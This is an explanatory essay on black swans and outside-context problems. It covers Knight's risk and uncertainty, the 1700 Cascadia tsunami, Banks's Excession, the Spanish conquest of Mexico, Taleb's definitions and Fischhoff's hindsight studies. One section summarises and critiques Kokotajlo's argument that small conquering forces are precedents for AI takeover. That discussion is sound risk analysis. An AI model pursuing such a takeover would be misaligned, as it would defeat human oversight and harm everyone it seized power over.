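# Black swans and outside-context problems: how to think about catastrophes nobody foresees

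## Risk, uncertainty and events missing from a model

Black swans and outside-context problems are large events that hardly anybody sees coming. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, made the term "black swan" famous in a 2007 book. He defined it as an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks predictable only once people explain it afterwards. The term "outside-context problem" comes from *Excession*, a 1996 science-fiction novel by Iain M. Banks. It means a threat that a society lacks the concepts to anticipate and that usually overwhelms it. Engineers, central-bank economists and AI researchers have since borrowed one term or the other.

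Both ideas concern a weakness in how people ordinarily prepare for disaster. Planners list what could happen, judge how likely each event is, and spend accordingly, so an event that nobody listed gets no budget. The literature on both terms therefore keeps returning to the question of what people can know and do about unlisted events.

The question is most pressing for existential catastrophes, which are events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving survivors unable ever to recover. None has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. Anyone who estimates the risk has to rely on theory and on having thought of the right dangers.

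### Probability models

A probability model consists of a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. The probabilities add up to one, so anyone who uses the model treats it as certain that something on the list will happen.

The list of possible outcomes for a die has six entries, each with a probability of one sixth. Nobody has to throw the die to learn this, and the economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, thought it would be ridiculous to throw a perfect die a few hundred thousand times to find the chance of each face. Even this list is incomplete, since a die can roll off the table and down a drain, but the omission hardly matters because the players can find another die and throw again.

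Fire insurance works differently. No principle fixes the share of a town's houses that will burn next year, so somebody has to count. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 similar houses and draws up this table from its records (the figures are invented):

| Outcome for a house in one year | Houses out of 10,000 | Probability | Average loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 9,950 | 0.9950 | 0 |
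| Partial damage | 45 | 0.0045 | 20,000 |
| House destroyed | 5 | 0.0005 | 300,000 |

Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results gives 90 + 150 = 240 dollars per house per year. An insurer that charges somewhat more than this should stay solvent without knowing which houses will burn. The more houses it insures, the less the number of fires varies as a percentage of the total. If houses catch fire independently, 10,000 of them will have about 50 fires a year, give or take about 7, or 14 per cent. A million houses will have about 5,000 fires, give or take 71, or 1.4 per cent. Knight compares this to champagne production, where some bottles always burst, but a producer who loses a steady proportion of them can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like wages, and pass it on to the customer.

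All of this assumes that houses burn independently. The table does not include a fire that spreads from roof to roof and destroys half the town, so the premium of 240 dollars would look right every year until such a fire happened.

### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

Knight called the die's numbers *a priori* probabilities and the insurer's numbers statistical probabilities. He thought the statistical kind was shakier because it depends on grouping like with like, and houses are not alike in the way that throws of a die are. Actuaries can keep dividing houses into finer classes, but Knight doubted that they would ever arrive at a true probability for a particular house. A badly chosen group can also mislead. American soldiers in the Philippines once had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States, but this doesn't show that the islands were healthy,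 because the general population includes people of every age.

Knight then described a kind of judgment made without grouping similar cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can measure some of the factors, guess at others, and arrive at an estimate. He may even attach a degree of confidence to it. But he has no large set of similar decisions to count, and Knight held that it was meaningless to speak of an objective probability that the manufacturer had judged correctly.

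Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can measure the probability, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. Knight drew the distinction to explain profit. Businesses can insure against measurable risks or absorb them into their costs, so under perfect competition such risks should leave nobody with a lasting profit. Knight argued that profit exists because some people act under uncertainty.

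Knight did not think the boundary between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Someone willing to treat very different factories as similar could look up what proportion of factory extensions succeed. He also conceded that a person facing a single decision will treat his own estimate much like any other odds. Defenders of subjective probability go further and argue that people can express any belief about a one-off event as the odds at which they would bet on it, so Knightian uncertainty is only risk with poor data. That is a fair reply about the factory, but it fails for an event nobody has thought of, because nobody can name odds on it.

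Knight does not make clear whether he meant to include such events. In the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, Barth and Schreft (2025) observe that he never states whether people under uncertainty know the set of possible events, although he implies that they do. One sentence in his eighth chapter suggests otherwise. After listing five ways in which people differ in dealing with uncertainty, Knight briefly adds a sixth factor for completeness: occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

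### Known and unknown unknowns

Eighty years later Knight's leftover category got a popular name, "unknown unknowns". At a Pentagon briefing in February 2002, a journalist told Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, of reports that there was no direct link between Saddam Hussein's Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and also unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know".

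In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld gives an example of each. That gravity makes objects fall is a known known. The exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme is a known unknown, a gap that asking the right questions might fill. His example of an unknown unknown is the attacks of September 2001, in which nineteen hijackers used airliners as missiles. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) point out that engineers already knew this vocabulary in the 1950s. Rumsfeld heard a variant from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. Members of that commission worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. Several countries' missiles turned out to be more advanced than the briefers had thought.

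The distinction is sound, but it did not answer the journalist, because the possibility of wholly unsuspected dangers is not evidence for any particular suspected one. People had already thought of a link between Iraq and terrorists and were arguing about it, so it was a known unknown.

Barth and Schreft define the three categories in terms of a probability model. For a known known, people have the list of possible events and can estimate their probabilities. This is looser than Rumsfeld's version, in which a known known is a plain fact. For a known unknown, they have the list but not the probabilities. For an unknown unknown, they lack the list and therefore the probabilities too. Barth and Schreft count both kinds of unknown as Knightian uncertainty, so the term covers events people have thought of as well as events nobody has.

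### Three ways to miss a flood

People fail to foresee events for different reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, planners designing a port city's flood defences may underrate a flood, omit it, or be unable to conceive of it.

The simplest error is to underrate an event that is on the list. Suppose planners consider a storm surge high enough to top the sea wall and, after sixty years of tide readings without one, give it a chance of 1 in 1,000 in any year. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the risk over fifty years is about 39 per cent, not the 5 per cent or so they expect. Their sixty years of readings were weak evidence, because even at 1 in 100 a year, sixty years without such a surge is more likely than not. An extreme event that people know is possible but treat as too unlikely to plan for is usually called a grey swan.

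A real example of omission comes from the Pacific coast of North America. Before the mid-1980s, according to NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, people there thought of tsunamis as waves from far across the ocean, which would allow hours for evacuation. They worried little about tsunamis from nearby earthquakes because no written record described one, and scientists believed that the Cascadia subduction zone, where several plates of the Earth's crust slide under North America, could not produce a great earthquake. Inferring from the lack of a record that no such tsunami had occurred is much the same reasoning that had worried Rumsfeld's commission.

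The inference was wrong. In the 1990s American and Japanese researchers studied three-century-old administrative records of a destructive tsunami that had reached Japan without the usual warning of a nearby earthquake. From these and other clues, they concluded that a magnitude 9 earthquake had struck the Pacific Northwest on the evening of 26 January 1700, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). The earthquake released thirty times as much energy as the largest recorded in California. Later work by USGS scientists indicates that the coast sank by more than a metre in places.

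A port on that coast could have put this flood on its list much earlier. Everyone involved knew what earthquakes and tsunamis were, and some of the evidence was in Japanese archives. Rumsfeld uses the economist Thomas Schelling's phrase "poverty of expectations" to describe a similar failure before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Once researchers had found the missing entry, they could put a number on it. Penn State's *The 1700 Cascadia Megathrust Earthquake and the Future of Cascadia Margin* counts seven major earthquakes in the past 3,500 years, between 200 and 900 years apart, and gives a chance of around 12 per cent for the next great one within fifty years. A crude check comes close. Seven in 3,500 years is one in 500 on average, and at a constant rate the chance of at least one in fifty years is

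$$1 - e^{-50/500} \approx 0.095,$$

or 9.5 per cent.

Suppose, with invented costs, that storms do an average of 1 million dollars of damage to the port each year and that a great tsunami would do 5 billion. A 1-in-500 chance each year of losing 5 billion dollars adds an expected loss of 10 million a year, so the planners' old total of 1 million left out 10 million of the 11 million dollars in expected annual damage. If they had only been unsure of their storm figures, they could have doubled them to see how the total changed. They could not test the tsunami figures this way because their table had no row for a tsunami.

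Underrating an event can be hard to distinguish from omitting it. Scientists believed that Cascadia could not produce a great earthquake, so a planner who trusted them would in effect have given a local tsunami a probability of zero. Either way, the tsunami would add nothing to the expected damage. Whether an event is missing also depends on whose list of risks it is. In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, the risk researcher Terje Aven (2015) sorts extreme surprises into unknown unknowns, events that other people know about but "we" do not, and events that people judge too improbable to believe in. Cascadia could belong to any of these categories, depending on the person. People along the Pacific Northwest coast told stories about a night when Thunderbird fought Whale, and geologists eventually began to listen to them.

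Scientific American's *Thunderbird and the Orphan Tsunami* describes how Japanese officials reported the flooding and compensated the damage, but the headman of Miho never found out where the water had come from. He had no way to, because the cause was one plate of crust slipping under another on the far side of the ocean, and in 1700 nobody anywhere had the concept of a crustal plate. Even a diligent harbour official could not have listed a rupture of the Cascadia subduction zone among the risks to his port.

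Even so, the event was only partly inconceivable, because the official lacked a concept for the cause but had one for the harm. Japan had already had other tsunamis that no one could connect to an earthquake, so he could have written "great wave, cause unknown" and moved the storehouses uphill. Banks's outside-context problem is the extreme case, in which a society has no concept for the threat itself. Taleb's black swan belongs mainly with the omitted events, although Aven also applies the name to events that people thought of and dismissed. Decision theorists use "unawareness" to mean not having conceived of an outcome, whether or not one could have.

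Better statistics can correct a model that underestimates the risk of a flood. If the model omits floods altogether, planners need to search more widely, for example in foreign archives or among people they do not usually consult. Neither remedy helps much with a cause that nobody can yet describe, but storing supplies on high ground protects them from flooding whatever the cause.

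## 1996: Banks's outside-context problem

Iain M. Banks set *Excession* in the Culture, an interstellar society that has abolished scarcity. Hugely intelligent machines called Minds run it, mostly with good intentions, and few of its neighbours can threaten it. Then a perfectly black sphere appears at the edge of Culture space. It seems to be older than the universe, and the Minds cannot find out what it is.

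Banks explains their predicament with a story about an island. A tribe has tamed its large, fertile island, invented the wheel or writing, befriended or enslaved its neighbours, and put its spare labour into building temples to itself. One day an iron ship without sails steams into the bay. Men with "long funny-looking sticks" come ashore and announce that the islanders are now subjects of an emperor, who expects taxes, and that some holy men would like to meet their priests. Banks writes that most civilizations meet such a problem just once, much as "a sentence encountered a full stop". Eruditorum Press's *Cultural Marxism 5* rates the passage as very possibly his most quoted.

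Banks got the idea partly from *Civilization*, a 1991 computer game in which the player starts with a band of settlers and builds an empire. In an interview quoted in Reactor's *On Iain M. Banks and the Video Game that Inspired Excession* (2015), he described doing well until a battleship steamed in against the player's wooden sailing ships.

The game supplied only part of the island story. A *Civilization* player, unlike the islanders, knows what a battleship is and has just fallen behind. The player can also start again. Peter Tieryas, who wrote the Reactor article, did so when ships full of men with guns reached his spearmen.

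The plot of the novel goes further than either example. The islanders are ignorant as well as weak, but the sphere baffles even the Minds, which are far cleverer than any human being. The Minds have the phrase "outside-context problem" and a stock story to illustrate it, but neither helps them work out what the sphere is for.

The Affront, a species whose systematic cruelty appals the Culture, exploits the confusion by stealing mothballed Culture warships and trying to claim the sphere. Some of the Minds handling the crisis have secretly encouraged the theft because it gives them an excuse for war against the Affront. A ship called the *Sleeper Service* sends 80,000 warships towards the sphere. The sphere releases a wave of destructive energy and relents only when the ship transmits a copy of its own mind. The Culture survives because the sphere, the stronger party, then chooses to vanish.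 The epilogue reveals that the sphere is a sentient being that judged the civilizations it met not yet ready for whatever lies beyond their universe.

### Which parts of the island story matter

Eruditorum Press considers the phrase "outside-context problem" the Culture novels' most enduring contribution to the wider culture. It credits Banks with telling of first contact from the weaker side's perspective, when science fiction nearly always takes the stronger side's. Academics have mostly been interested in other aspects of *Excession*. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* surveys critics and political theorists who write about the Culture's politics and how machines govern it. This scholarship doesn't provide a theory of threats that nobody can imagine, so people who study risk have only Banks's phrase and a good example to borrow.

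The example has four features that a definition might include. Nobody on the island had conceived of a steamship, nothing in the tribe's experience resembled one, the strangers were far more powerful, and the tribe had no chance to learn from a first defeat. Changing one feature at a time shows how much each matters.

Suppose canoe traders have brought rumours of iron ships that take over islands. The tribe now has the concept of such a ship, so its arrival is no longer strictly an outside-context problem, but the ship is just as dangerous. The rumour helps only if it comes early enough, and with enough detail, for the islanders to act on it. With a day's warning they could hide their children, but they would need longer to make peace with the neighbours they have enslaved.

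Now suppose the islanders have had no warning, but the strangers arrive in an unfamiliar vessel with clubs no better than the tribe's own. The islanders will be astonished, but they will still be able to feed the visitors or kill them. The surprise does little harm because there is no large gap in power between the two groups.

The ship's origin matters less. The tribe would be no better off if familiar neighbours across the strait had built it in secret. Unfamiliarity matters, but it largely follows from the missing concept, since people who had already seen a steamship would have the idea of one. People can still have a concept of something unfamiliar, because they can imagine things they have never seen.

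Finally, suppose that the first ship strikes a reef and the next arrives twenty years later. The first was still an outside-context problem, but the second is not, because the islanders have had time to think about the first. Having no second chance makes such a problem deadlier, but does not put it outside the tribe's context. The essential features are therefore the missing concept and the gap in power, and the tribe with the rumours shows that people can acquire the concept without narrowing the gap.

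### The Aztecs and the story of the white gods

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is the obvious historical test of Banks's idea. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed with about five hundred Spaniards and marched on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had about a quarter of a million people. The city fell two years later. In the familiar version, the Aztecs took the newcomers for gods and Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, who had promised to return from the east in the year the Spaniards landed. If that were true, the Aztecs would have been even more helpless than Banks's islanders, able to understand the strangers only in religious terms.

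The historian Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds little evidence for the story. Cortés wrote the only account that certainly dates from the conquest, and he never claimed that anyone took him for a god. His former chaplain Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first to print the claim, in 1552. No source from before the conquest describes Quetzalcoatl leaving or promising to return. The pieces of the legend first appear together in the 1560s, in a work that a Spanish friar compiled with native assistants. In that work, people also mistake an earlier captain for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the coincidence of dates.

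The Nahuas, the Nahuatl-speaking peoples of central Mexico, did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend explains that the word could also mean a capricious power or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony. The Nahuas normally identified people by their town or office, so they lacked a concept for the strangers, but they improvised quickly. A friar who arrived in 1524 wrote that people in the first villages thought a horse and its rider were one creature, and that they realized their mistake within days.

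Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, also rejects the story of the white gods. He and Townsend both think people made the conquest look foretold after it was over, but they disagree about who wanted that story. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reported that Restall blamed both churchmen who hoped to make the conquest look providential and native scribes from a group unfriendly to the Aztecs. Townsend thinks the scribes were sons and grandsons of the Aztec elite. Their fathers' generation had been accused of foreseeing nothing, so they preferred to write that their forebears had read the omens correctly.

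### Rumours before 1519

Rodrigo Martínez disagrees that the omens were pure invention, arguing in *Contactos y presagios* that they preserve real news of the Spaniards, garbled as it passed from mouth to mouth. In 1502 Columbus robbed a trading canoe from Mesoamerica in the Gulf of Honduras, and Martínez reasons that the merchants must have talked about it in every port they visited. Survivors of a Spanish shipwreck lived among the Maya from 1511. López de Gómara writes that people on the coast brought Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, a chest that had washed up in a storm and held a sword nobody could break.

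Much of this evidence is weak. The merchants' gossip is conjecture, and López de Gómara had already spread one unreliable story. The evidence improves from 1517, when the first of two Spanish expeditions fought battles on the coast. Bernal Díaz, a soldier on both, wrote that Moctezuma received painted reports of the fighting. According to Townsend, all the sources agree that Moctezuma had lookouts watching the sea after the first Spanish ship appeared. The Aztecs were therefore like the tribe that had heard rumours, which in their case began about two years before Cortés arrived.

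Moctezuma sensibly used the time to gather information. When Cortés landed, the emperor sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and messengers kept him informed as the Spaniards marched inland. According to a later chronicle, he ordered priests and sages to search their libraries and traditions for any mention of such people. They found nothing, although one man warned that the first explorers had only come to scout a route and that others would return.

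The Aztecs got something like a second chance in 1520, when they drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed between four and six hundred of them on the causeways, along with at least a thousand of their native allies. During the war they made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to spoil the gunners' aim, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They also captured a cannon, but sank it in the lake because they had neither the powder nor the skill to fire it.

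### Why they lost anyway

Townsend (2019), in a short piece on her book *Fifth Sun*, wrote that the Aztecs recognized they had "a technological problem, not a spiritual one". People in the Old World had farmed full-time for ten thousand years and people in the New World for perhaps three thousand, so it was almost as if Renaissance Europe had met the ancient Sumerians. Her earlier article lists horses, steel armour, ships and printing presses among the technologies that mattered. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came early the next year. Towns changed sides as they saw the reinforcements arrive. Townsend thinks that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded.

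Restall gives technology a smaller role. In an extract from his book, posted by Far Outliers (2012) as *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, he attributes most of the outcome to disease, native disunity and steel swords. Firearms were scarce, and the powder got damp. He thinks an expedition like Cortés's would very probably have failed if any one of the three factors had been missing, and he points out that more expeditions failed than succeeded. He and Townsend disagree largely because she asks whether Europeans would have won in the end, whereas he asks why these particular men did.

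Disease is the hardest factor to weigh. Townsend argues that it did not settle the war, because it weakened the Spaniards' native allies as well as the Aztecs. But in an interview with Mexico News Daily about *Fifth Sun*, she spoke of a "horrific disease" in 1520–21 and new outbreaks roughly every twenty years, and in the book she estimates that epidemics eventually reduced the population by almost two-thirds.

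Recent historians put more weight on alliances. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books that turn away from explanations based on technology and disease. In one, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which peoples such as the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, used the Spaniards for their own purposes. According to Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's review, Restall's later book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* similarly argues that the final siege was a war among Nahua factions, though Cañizares-Esguerra complains that Restall still portrays only the Spaniards as cruel.

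If these historians are right, the arrival of the Spanish was a disaster for the Aztecs and an opportunity for the neighbouring Tlaxcalans. The Tlaxcalans knew no more about Spain than the Aztecs did, but they wanted to bring the Aztecs down and, like the Affront in Banks's novel, tried to turn the arrival to their advantage.

### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, uses the same history to make a different argument. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he disputes the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Alongside Cortés, he discusses Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three won with tiny forces and, in his view, a technological lead that was useful but far from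 overwhelming.

Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to five hundred local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Incas, however, misjudged Pizarro and did not expect him to kidnap their emperor.

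The historians' evidence counts against parts of this. Kokotajlo wrote that the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success, but Restall says most expeditions failed, so small forces won less reliably than three famous victories suggest. Kokotajlo also described Cortés as cut off from resupply, which is hard to reconcile with the ships Townsend counts. He acknowledged at the outset that he was not a historian, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion had not changed.

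When readers objected that disease explained most of the conquests, Kokotajlo replied that it had not helped Afonso. The reply is reasonable, but Afonso's case is also the least like that of Banks's island. Kokotajlo himself says the two sides had similar technology, and the Ottomans could even hire European mercenaries. Rulers around the Indian Ocean may have underrated the Portuguese, but they knew what an armed ship was. Kokotajlo's examples are mainly evidence about how large a gap in power a conqueror needs, and much less about what happens when people cannot conceive of the threat.

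### Ignorance or weakness

In Mexico, the Aztecs seem to have suffered more from weakness than from ignorance. Townsend argues that Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his capital because he understood the military position. He knew by then that they won battles in the open field. Even if his forces could have destroyed them by sheer numbers, the casualties would have ruined him politically, because the surrounding peoples put up with Aztec rule in exchange for peace.

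Moctezuma's ignorance did put him at a disadvantage. He could count the men on the beach but could not tell how many more there were across the ocean. Europeans, meanwhile, had been printing reports about the New World for years. In July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the Aztecs were still deciding what to call the Spaniards, while Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec treasures that the Spaniards had sent to an exhibition in Brussels.

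But it is hard to say what Moctezuma could have done with a full description of Spain in 1517. It would not have given him horses or steel within two years, and Townsend dismisses the idea that a luckier Aztec king might have modernized the country as Japan did in the Meiji era. If Restall is right about disunity, the most useful step would have been to come to terms with the Tlaxcalans before Cortés did. Moctezuma could have done that without knowing Spain existed, and it would have helped against any invader, though it would not have stopped the epidemic.

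## 2001 to 2010: Taleb's black swan and disputes over its definition

Unlike Banks, Taleb defined his term, and people have argued about the definition ever since. He first wrote about black swans in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), which dealt mainly with luck in financial markets, and extended the idea to history, science and private life in *The Black Swan* (2007). The image is much older. The Roman poet Juvenal compared a rare bird to a black swan, and Europeans used the phrase for something impossible until Dutch sailors saw black swans in Western Australia in 1697.

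Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, summarizes the three attributes of a black swan as rarity, extreme impact and retrospective predictability. The event seems predictable in retrospect because people make up explanations for it afterwards. A black swan can be good luck, such as a runaway bestseller, as well as a disaster.

Taleb's full wording is stricter than "rarity" because it requires that "nothing in the past can convincingly point to [the event's] possibility". A once-a-century flood is rare, but it doesn't meet this requirement if town records describe earlier ones.

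*On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to the 2010 edition, keeps all three attributes. In a footnote, Taleb warns that the worst mistake readers make is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for every observer. He attributes black swans to the limits of people's knowledge and, above all, to their confidence in that knowledge. In another footnote, he distinguishes his subject from the old philosophical puzzle about whether a well-supported rule, such as one about swans, can have exceptions. Taleb cares about how much damage or good the exceptions do.

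Taleb's boldest claim is that a small number of black swans "explain almost everything in our world". He cites the outbreak of war in 1914, the rise of Hitler, the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the stock-market crash of 1987, and asks readers how many of the turning points in their own lives happened as planned. This is weak evidence, because people choose the events for their importance and judge afterwards how surprising they were. Taleb himself says that anecdotes selected to fit a story prove nothing, and he bases his claim on the mathematics of fat-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme values dominate the total. The historian Bruce Bennett, in *The Black Swan and the owl of Minerva*, describes Taleb's book as more a collection of essays than a unified work, and partly a personal manifesto.

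### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey that is well fed for a thousand days and killed on the next, as Yee (2009) retells it in a review of *The Black Swan*.

Suppose the turkey estimates its chances by a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. Someone who starts with no idea how often a thing happens, and then sees it happen on each of *n* days, should put the probability of its happening the next day at

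$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After one meal the turkey gives itself a 67 per cent chance of being fed the next day. After ten meals the figure is 92 per cent. The turkey is most confident on the morning it dies, when a thousand meals have raised the figure to 99.9 per cent.

The turkey's arithmetic is correct, but its evidence cannot show whether the farmer plans to kill it. A farmer who keeps turkeys as pets will feed them every day, and so will a farmer who is fattening them for Thanksgiving. Both theories predict a thousand meals with certainty, so a thousand meals give no reason to prefer either. A turkey that began by thinking the two equally likely would still think so on the last morning. To tell which kind of farmer it had, it needed a different kind of evidence, such as what had happened to last year's turkeys.

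The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who has known the date for weeks. This is what Taleb means when he denies that black swans are objective. Similarly, he says the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the hijackers. He advises people to avoid being the turkey by finding out where they are vulnerable. This advice is of limited use to those who cannot escape the danger. A penned turkey that knew the butcher's plans still could not get out, and Moctezuma was in much the same position.

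### Events that happen because nobody expects them

Taleb also argues that an event can happen partly because people don't expect it. He writes that if people had considered the September 11 attacks a serious possibility on September 10, 2001, fighter planes would have been circling over New York, airliners would have had locked bulletproof cockpit doors, and the attacks would not have happened.

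This works because the attackers choose their method. Suppose they have ten possible methods and the defenders guard against the nine they have thought of. The attackers then have good reason to use the tenth, even if it was no more attractive than the others at first. Once the defenders guard against that too, the attackers will look for an eleventh. Taleb agrees that something else might have happened instead. He finds a similar pattern in business. If a winning idea for a restaurant were obvious, a nearby competitor would already be using it.

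The argument does not apply to his other example, the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If people had expected it, fewer would have lived near the shore and a warning system would have been in place, so fewer would have died, but the earthquake and tsunami would still have happened. Taleb's conclusion that "what you know cannot really hurt you" is too strong for either case, because people can know about a danger and be unable or unwilling to act on it.

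Taleb sees why people might be unwilling to act before a disaster. He imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked cockpit doors by 10 September 2001. The attacks never happen, the airlines resent the cost, and the legislator loses office and dies thinking he achieved nothing. Disasters prevented this way go unrecorded, so a list of past black swans includes only failures, and nobody can use it to work out how often foresight succeeds.

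### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

Psychologists had already tested Taleb's claim that people explain such events too easily afterwards. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He recalls in *Hindsight bias* that one inspiration was Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, which showed how people afterwards blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

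Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The war had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group was not told what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

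Students who knew no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57.2 per cent. A Gurkha victory did not happen, but students who believed it had gave it an average of 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent among those who knew no outcome. Fischhoff repeated the procedure with a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons across these events, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points.

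The result the students had heard also affected which facts they considered relevant. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won gave 5.78 to the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who had heard no result gave it 4.28, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. This is close to what Taleb means by concocting an explanation.

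A higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments, in which students who had read an outcome were supposed to ignore it.

| What students who had read an outcome estimated | Reported outcomes that gained | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| How likely each outcome was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 |
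| What they would have said without knowing the outcome | 13 of 16 | 9.2 |
| What other students, who did not know it, had said | 14 of 16 | 8.7 |

Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. In related work, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

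FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study, two of which failed. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the study's second experiment in 2021 with 890 people. Seda and colleagues, whose 2025 attempt failed, had preregistered it by publishing their plan before collecting data, and they concluded that the original had low replicability.

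Even taken at face value, the experiments support only part of Taleb's claim. A shift of about 11 points is far too small to make an event look predictable, and only 2.1 per cent of the students who had read an outcome called it certain. All the students also saw a list of every outcome, so the experiments cannot measure hindsight about something nobody had imagined. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which suggests it might be stronger still for a black swan. But it also appeared for a small colonial war and a patient in therapy. If people rationalize ordinary events too, rationalization does not distinguish black swans from other events.

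### Can anyone identify a black swan beforehand?

In *Dissecting the Black Swan* (2009), the economist Jochen Runde treats the other two attributes as essential: people had not even imagined the event as a possibility, and its impact was significant. Both depend on the observers, who also decide what counts as significant. Runde concludes that black swans could occur in a perfectly deterministic world. For example, the turkey's fate could have been fixed from the day it hatched and still have surprised the turkey.

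One objection to Taleb's definition is that if nothing in the past points to an event, nobody can recognize it as a black swan in advance, and anyone who names one has already imagined it. Taleb accepts this. G. L. Musgrave noted in 2009, in an extract in MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, that Taleb rebuffed people who wanted a list of future black swans. Taleb thinks people should become robust to errors instead of trying to predict better. For example, a bank can find out how much it would lose in a crash without knowing what will cause it.

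Runde nevertheless calls it paradoxical that Taleb forecast the financial crisis of 2008, "the great Black Swan" for most people. Musgrave thought Taleb had predicted only that such a crisis could happen. Either way, the paradox is mild, because the crisis could be a black swan for bankers who had never imagined it but not for Taleb.

Imagining an event is harder to define. Runde and two colleagues returned to this problem in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (2016), using roulette as an example. American wheels have a pocket marked 00 and European wheels do not. A gambler at an American table who has heard only of European wheels will not think of 00. Another gambler knows both kinds but wrongly believes that this wheel is European, so she thinks of 00 and rules it out. A third rules out 12 because it has come up three times running. The ball can surprise all three, but only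 the first gambler never imagined the outcome, while the other two considered it and wrongly ruled it out. Runde's phrase "not even imagined as a possibility" clearly fits the first gambler and only arguably fits the others.

### Is the class too wide?

Taleb's examples vary widely. A review in Times Higher Education lists the First World War, the attacks of September 2001, Hurricane Katrina, the theory of relativity and the spread of Aids. Taleb writes that "just about everything of significance around you might qualify" as a black swan. If importance alone makes an event a black swan, the claim that black swans explain everything important has little content. It is informative only if people can judge how unexpected an event was separately from how much it mattered.

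Some of the examples look doubtful on that test. European general staffs had drawn up plans for a continental war well before 1914, and engineers built the internet deliberately over decades. But hardly anybody foresaw where these things would lead. Taleb seems to have moved towards this view. In 2007 he asked readers whether they could have guessed "the spread of the Internet", and in the 2010 edition he asked about "the effect of the spread of the Internet". He also added "the consequences of" to his question about the rise of Islamic fundamentalism. The revised claim is easier to defend, but the class of black swans remains wide, because almost any large development has consequences that nobody foresaw.

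Taleb has little patience with arguments over definitions, which he says practitioners leave for the weekend. That is reasonable for a trader who just wants to survive a crash, but less reasonable for someone making a claim about how much of history black swans explain, because the answer depends on which events count as black swans.

### The statisticians' reply

Taleb was rude about statisticians, and in 2007 *The American Statistician* gave several of them space to respond. The extracts in MacTutor are friendlier than one might expect. The journal's editors, Westfall and Hilbe, recommended *The Black Swan* for its ideas but complained that Taleb had judged the whole profession from a small, biased sample, the kind of inference he warns against. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought statisticians would find little new in the book. He judged Taleb "maybe 20 percent wrong", but on matters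 central to statisticians' work.

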